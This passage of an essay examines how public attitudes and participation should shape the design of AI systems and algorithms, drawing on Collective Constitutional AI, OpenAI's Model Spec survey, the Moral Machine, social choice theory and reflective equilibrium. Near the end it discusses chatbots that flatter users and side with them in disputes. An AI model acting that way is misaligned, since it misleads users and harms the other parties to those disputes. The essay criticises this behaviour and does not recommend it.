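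The more serious omission was the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that recipients rarely know where their food comes from. Staff at the shelters and pantries spoke for them instead. Staff can reasonably do so on questions of delivery, but a steady supply may matter more to a pantry manager than to someone who lives out of reach of any pantry.

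Participants had the most control over the questions in the public constitution, because they could write their own statements. But according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumes there will be a chatbot. The researchers also started the discussion with 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. Moderators removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. Some AI systems can now send emails and use websites, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question.

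OpenAI kept tighter control by choosing both the prompts and the possible answers. This made it easier to compare people's views with particular parts of the Model Spec, but gave participants little opportunity to raise objections that no prompt covered.

In every case, somebody could set the participants' views aside. The dispatcher's veto is the easiest to defend, since it applies to one delivery at a time and lets the dispatcher act on facts the algorithm lacks, such as a broken freezer at a shelter. Almost all participants welcomed it. A company's veto over a specification affects every user, and outsiders can judge it only if the company publishes what it rejected and why. OpenAI published its data and described some of the proposals it turned down, which makes its decisions easier to challenge than those of a company that reports only the changes it made.

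### Comparisons the reports lack

Lee and colleagues compared their food project's algorithm with the dispatchers, but the algorithm both considered every eligible organisation and applied the participants' priorities. They also tested an algorithm that chose recipients at random. Its Gini index was 32, which is more equal than the 42 of the participants' algorithm, so much of the improvement in equality could have come from breaking the dispatchers' habits. The participants' priorities do seem to have mattered in sending food to poorer areas, which random choice would not have favoured. To find out whether the 23 participants were needed, the researchers could have added an algorithm that weighted every factor equally, or one that the three staff members designed alone. If either had sent the food to much the same places, consulting the other participants would have made little difference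 to who was fed.

Consultation might still have made people trust the service more. Participants reported greater trust in the algorithm and the charity, though at least one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on poverty. But participants had also spent hours with friendly researchers, and one donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust them. Most people affected by an algorithm will never meet its designers. Researchers could tell some recipient organisations that people like them had helped to design the system, tell others nothing, and compare how much each group trusted the same decisions.

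The two constitutions provide a better comparison, because everything else about the training was the same. However, the public's constitution was also free of repetition and more positive in tone, and either feature could have affected the model. A third constitution, with Anthropic's principles rewritten in the public's style, would help separate the effects of content and wording. Another sample of 1,000 Americans might also have produced a different list, so repeating the whole process would show how much of the result reflected public opinion and how much depended on who took part.

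OpenAI's figure of 80% agreement should be compared with two other rates. The first is how often participants agreed with one another. If two people agreed only 80% of the time, no single document could be expected to do much better. The second is how often GPT-5 Thinking would have agreed with participants without consulting the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. If the model had agreed with people 78% of the time without the document, the 80% figure would mostly reflect that training and would be little evidence of whether the public supports the Model Spec.

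## When evidence about attitudes should change a design

Suppose OpenAI surveyed everyone on Earth and found that 80% approved of its Model Spec. Their approval would not by itself show that the rules were right. This is an example of what philosophers call the is–ought problem. No conclusion about how things ought to be follows solely from statements about how things are.

Such an argument needs a "bridging premise" to connect the fact to the conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains. In its example, a demolition crew is about to blow up a factory when a thermal monitor shows a person inside. The monitor only detects heat, so the conclusion that the crew should stop also depends on the unstated, obvious premise that one shouldn't kill an innocent person.

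The missing premise is usually less obvious in arguments from public attitudes. The argument "Most people want cars to spare children, so cars should spare children" depends on a premise like "cars should do whatever most people want". Few people would accept that premise if most people wanted cars to spare white people.

### Four uses of the evidence

Evidence about attitudes can still bear on a design in at least four ways, each with its own premise.

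| Use | What the evidence shows | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about consequences | How people will behave if a machine acts in a certain way | That behaviour is good or bad |
| Limit on what people will accept | Which designs people will refuse | A design that people accept will do more good than a better one that they refuse |
| Clue to what is right | What people judge to be right | Their judgements are reliable on this question |
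| Democratic instruction | What people chose | They had a right to decide, and the procedure was fair |

The least controversial use of evidence about attitudes is to predict a design's consequences. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated far more when they could turn a dial towards profit than when they had to write explicit rules. A designer who thinks cheating is bad has a reason to leave out the dial, whether or not users like having one.

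Treating public attitudes as a limit on design can mean accepting a second-best option. Awad and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, point out that even a policy with a strong moral case may be unworkable if the public rejects it wholesale. *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a paper on policy for human tissue samples, cites the destruction of millions of newborns' blood samples as an example of what can happen when policymakers ignore public views.

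In an invented example, an ideal rule for driverless cars would prevent 10 injuries per 1,000 users, and a more popular rule would prevent 8. If 50% of people would use cars with the ideal rule and 80% would use cars with the popular one, the ideal rule prevents 5 injuries per 1,000 people and the popular rule prevents 6.4. But if an information campaign raised acceptance of the ideal rule to 70%, it would prevent 7 and become the better choice.

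Attitudes therefore limit a design only while they last, and some should not limit it at all. If many customers refused to use a taxi service that also carried a minority they disliked, the same calculation could favour excluding the minority. A designer also has to judge which refusals it is legitimate to accommodate.

Using people's attitudes as a clue to what is right assumes that people can recognise what is right. The usual argument for trusting large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

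The theorem also assumes that people judge independently. If all 101 took their answer from the same chatbot, the majority would be no more reliable than the chatbot. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) notes that weaker versions of the theorem relax these assumptions, but someone still has to show that their own conditions hold for the particular question. Moral experts could also vote among themselves, so the theorem doesn't automatically favour the public over them. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, although people often turn to voting because they doubt that there is one.

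A democratic instruction depends on people having a right to decide, whether or not their views are correct. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for such a right concerns coercion. In one of their examples, an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because of the moral rules its designers gave it. The user isn't coerced if they can easily buy meat elsewhere. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, its designers have restricted what the user can do and may owe them a say in the rules.

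By this reasoning, the case for giving the public a say in design is stronger for driverless cars than for most chatbots, because chatbot users can usually switch to another one, while pedestrians can't choose which company's cars they encounter.

Steingrüber and Baum also see gaps in the argument. A regulator could prevent the coercion without a vote by ensuring that people can choose between systems with different rules. Any vote also rests on moral assumptions, such as that everyone's vote should count equally, which some of the people affected might reject. And the few principles everyone agrees on may not be enough to guide a machine. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that a mixture of expert judgement and public input may work best, at least for some applications.

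### Moral choices before anyone votes

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid making moral choices by consulting the public. Someone must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

A car that learns its driving style from its passengers leaves everyone else out of the decision. The passengers may like speed, but the pollution affects everyone. One study that Baum cites found that driverless cars' energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. Future generations and animals can't answer surveys, but designers who leave them out for that reason are still making a decision. A robot that learned to manage livestock only from farmers might treat the animals much worse than one whose designers had also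 considered the animals' interests.

How researchers measure attitudes can change the answer just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, with estimated rates from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that the future matters more than the present, and an infinite rate means that the future doesn't matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from the studies' methods. Even one person's behaviour and stated opinions can conflict. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learned from her driving would hurry, while a car that learned from her stated opinions would save energy.

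Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how aggregation can go wrong. Three raters agree that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful, but they disagree about whether a particular answer is both.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

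A company will give the answer if it asks about safety and helpfulness separately, but will withhold it if it asks only for an overall verdict.

Designers can't leave these choices to voters, because someone has to make them before a vote can begin. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries began with men voting on whether women could vote. He concludes that designers can't use public opinion to avoid thinking about ethics. Whether they count future generations, for example, may matter more than whether they consult the public.

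### Whether voting avoids moral judgement

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting only relocates moral choices. In their example, a program must decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child in the Vietnam War. They mark how three considerations bear on each option.

| Consideration | Censor the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | For | Against |
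| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

Someone has to choose between two rules. Under the first, an option needs at least two points in its favour, so the program must keep the post. Under the second, a single point against an option rules it out, so neither option is permissible.

Suppose the company asks its users to vote instead. Each user then weighs the considerations privately, but the company still has to decide whether a simple majority is enough or whether people who see a serious wrong can veto the result. People may not notice that this is a moral choice, because it now looks like a detail of the voting procedure.

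Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let others challenge and revise them. They also think individuals should decide some matters for themselves. For example, someone who believes nudity is wrong may want their phone to block nude pictures, whatever other users think.

Defenders of social choice can accept most of this and point out that a designer who consults nobody faces the same problem, because, as Seth Baum acknowledges, that designer has given standing only to themselves. Conitzer and colleagues expect that consulting more people will make systems fairer, leave fewer problems overlooked and win more support.

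The fairness argument is strongest when reasonable people still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. A designer who then follows their own opinion gives it more weight than anyone else's. An open procedure lets the losers see how the decision was made, check that their votes counted equally, and campaign for a different rule. Halpern and colleagues add that social choice theory provides a precise way to compare such rules.

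Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) defends a related account, in which AI should follow principles that come from the right kind of process and meet a standard of public justification.

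This defence applies only to procedures that are actually open, and not to the hidden voting rule in ordinary chatbot training.

Voting also has a rival as a way to handle moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be correct. Suppose a designer is 70% confident in a theory that gives 6 points to a rule for sparing children and 5 to a rule that ignores age. The designer's remaining 30% goes to a theory that gives them −10 and 5. The rule for sparing children then scores:

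0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1.2

The age-blind rule scores 5 and wins, although the theory the designer finds more likely slightly favours sparing children. This method needs no vote, but the designer still has to choose the probabilities and put both theories on one scale, so much depends on the designer's own judgement.

### Computational reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers often test principles against intuitions about particular cases, a method they call reflective equilibrium. When a principle implies a verdict that seems wrong, they can amend the principle, reject the intuition, or explain the intuition away as a mistake.

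Awad and colleagues propose a computational version in which researchers write the principles as formulas or code and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They then run the principles on test cases, look for conflicts with the intuitions, revise whichever seems wrong, and test again.

Kidney exchange shows how this might work. The example below follows the outline that Awad and colleagues give, with invented numbers.

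1. **State a principle.** The algorithm should maximise the number of transplants.
2. **Measure intuitions.** When several solutions allow the same number of transplants, survey respondents want to favour patients in good general health. They also say that income shouldn't matter. The programmers add good health as a tie-breaker.
3. **Test the result.** In a simulation, 100 poorer and 100 richer patients compete for 100 kidneys. Forty of the poorer patients and 60 of the richer ones are in good health, so the poorer group gets 40 kidneys and the richer group gets 60. A lottery would give each group about 50.
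4. **Identify the conflict.** Poorer patients tend to have more other illnesses, so the tie-breaker lets income matter indirectly.
5. **Revise.** The programmers now consider only illnesses that would shorten the life of the new kidney. By this test, 48 of the poorer patients and 52 of the richer ones qualify, and the gap falls from 20 kidneys to 4.
6. **Test again.** The researchers look for other effects, including effects outside medicine, such as on the job prospects of patients who remain ill.

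The survey supplied a tie-breaker that the original principle lacked, and the simulation then gave the programmers a reason to narrow it. But the method doesn't determine whether a gap of four kidneys is small enough.

Consistency also doesn't rule out prejudice, because prejudiced beliefs can be consistent with one another. The survey conflicted with the simulation only because respondents thought income irrelevant. If most respondents had thought that poor people deserved less, the two would have agreed, and nobody would have revised anything.

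Protection against this has to come from outside the survey. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, would let public preferences influence driverless cars only after screening them for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, develop this into a procedure. They argue that policymakers can't take policy directly from the Moral Machine's results but shouldn't disregard them.

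*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, summarises the steps. Researchers gather the views of the public and experts, screen them for prejudice, and give more weight to views both groups share. They then compare the remaining preferences with ethical theories, and give the preferences more weight where the theories conflict.

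This screening would probably catch open contempt for poor patients, since no major ethical theory today gives their lives less weight. It is less reliable against prejudices that experts share with the public, as when some philosophers of the past defended slavery. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* also concedes that it is not exactly clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way when the two conflict.

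Researchers can swap the groups in a question to see whether people apply the same standard to both. They can also report the views of people who would lose out separately. If healthy respondents favour the health criterion and chronically ill ones reject it, an average would hide the most important objection.

### Idealised preferences

Designers could instead try to follow what people *would* want if they were informed, attentive and unbiased. For kidney allocation, Awad and colleagues suggest starting with the weights fitted to people's choices, then adjusting them after experiments on what unbiased participants would choose.

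This can fill gaps in people's knowledge. According to Awad and colleagues, most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long someone can live on it. A person who learned this might change their priorities and be glad to have been corrected.

Evidence about attitudes can also reveal answers that depend on wording. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred the certain option by three to one. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, the preference almost exactly reversed.

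An attentive person would notice that the options were the same and choose consistently, but the experiment can't show which option they would choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that psychology can show what influences a moral judgement but not which influences distort it.

Corrections for bias are the hardest to justify, because calling a preference biased usually takes a moral judgement. Researchers can check a factual correction against the facts, and tired respondents may readily agree that they were careless. But many people give lower priority to kidney patients who drank heavily, and a researcher could remove this preference as prejudice against people with an addiction or keep it as a view about personal responsibility. The survey data would be the same in either case. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether designers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient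 feedback.

More reflection may not help either. Seth Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. Most people would not consider this an improvement on common sense. A designer also has to decide how long people should reflect and whether to have them do it alone or in a group, where they may be prone to groupthink.

Designers can reduce the danger by publishing the original answers beside the corrected ones and asking respondents whether they accept the corrections. If respondents reject them, the designer may still be right, but can no longer claim to be following the respondents' preferences.

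### Three findings and what they support

Players of the Moral Machine tended to spare the young, participants in experiments felt less outrage at biased algorithms than at biased people, and chatbot users preferred flattering replies. These findings about attitudes have different implications for design.

| Use | Sparing the young | Weak outrage at biased algorithms | Liking for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
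| Consequences | Little evidence | Bias may attract fewer complaints | Users may return more but apologise less |
| Limit | Most people seem willing to accept an age-blind rule | People may tolerate a biased system | A harsh chatbot may lose users |
| Clue | Years of life may matter | Intention may matter for blame | Little about what makes advice good |
| Instruction | Players couldn't vote for equality | Nobody asked what bias to allow | Other people in the dispute had no say |

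The preference for the young may be a clue that the number of years a victim loses matters morally. But it conflicts with the principle that everyone's life counts equally, and when given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore age. There is little sign that people would refuse to use a car that did so. The preference also carries little democratic authority, because the players were volunteers in an online game. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* (Behavioral Scientist), the Moral Machine team reject the idea that what is popular is always right and propose only a modest role for crowdsourced opinions.

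A designer could leave age out of crash decisions but still make the car slow down more around children, because they are more likely to run into the road.

People's weak outrage at biased algorithms is a reason to design safeguards that compensate for it, because people who are less angry may complain less, and the bias may then last longer. A company that wants to treat job applicants fairly should therefore test its hiring algorithm regularly rather than wait for complaints. The experiments didn't measure complaints, so this prediction could be wrong, but if it is, the company will have lost only the cost of some extra tests.

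The finding might also be evidence about blame, because a program has no contempt for the people it rejects. That doesn't make the discrimination more acceptable, since an applicant who loses a job to bias is no better off when a program makes the decision.

A company has to weigh users' liking for flattery against the finding that flattery left users less willing to apologise than criticism did. If it treats users' ratings as votes, it counts the views of only one side of each quarrel. It could keep the chatbot's tone friendly, since warm wording did not affect people's willingness to make amends, but stop the chatbot from automatically agreeing that the user was right. This needn't drive most users away, since only about half of the people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots chose the flattering one.

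The company could estimate users' idealised preferences by telling them how flattery affected people in the experiments and then asking which chatbot they wanted. Those who still chose flattery would have a good claim to it in matters that affect only themselves, such as praise for a poem they don't plan to show anyone. Their claim would be much weaker when they asked about a dispute with a friend, because the friend also has an interest in what the chatbot says.
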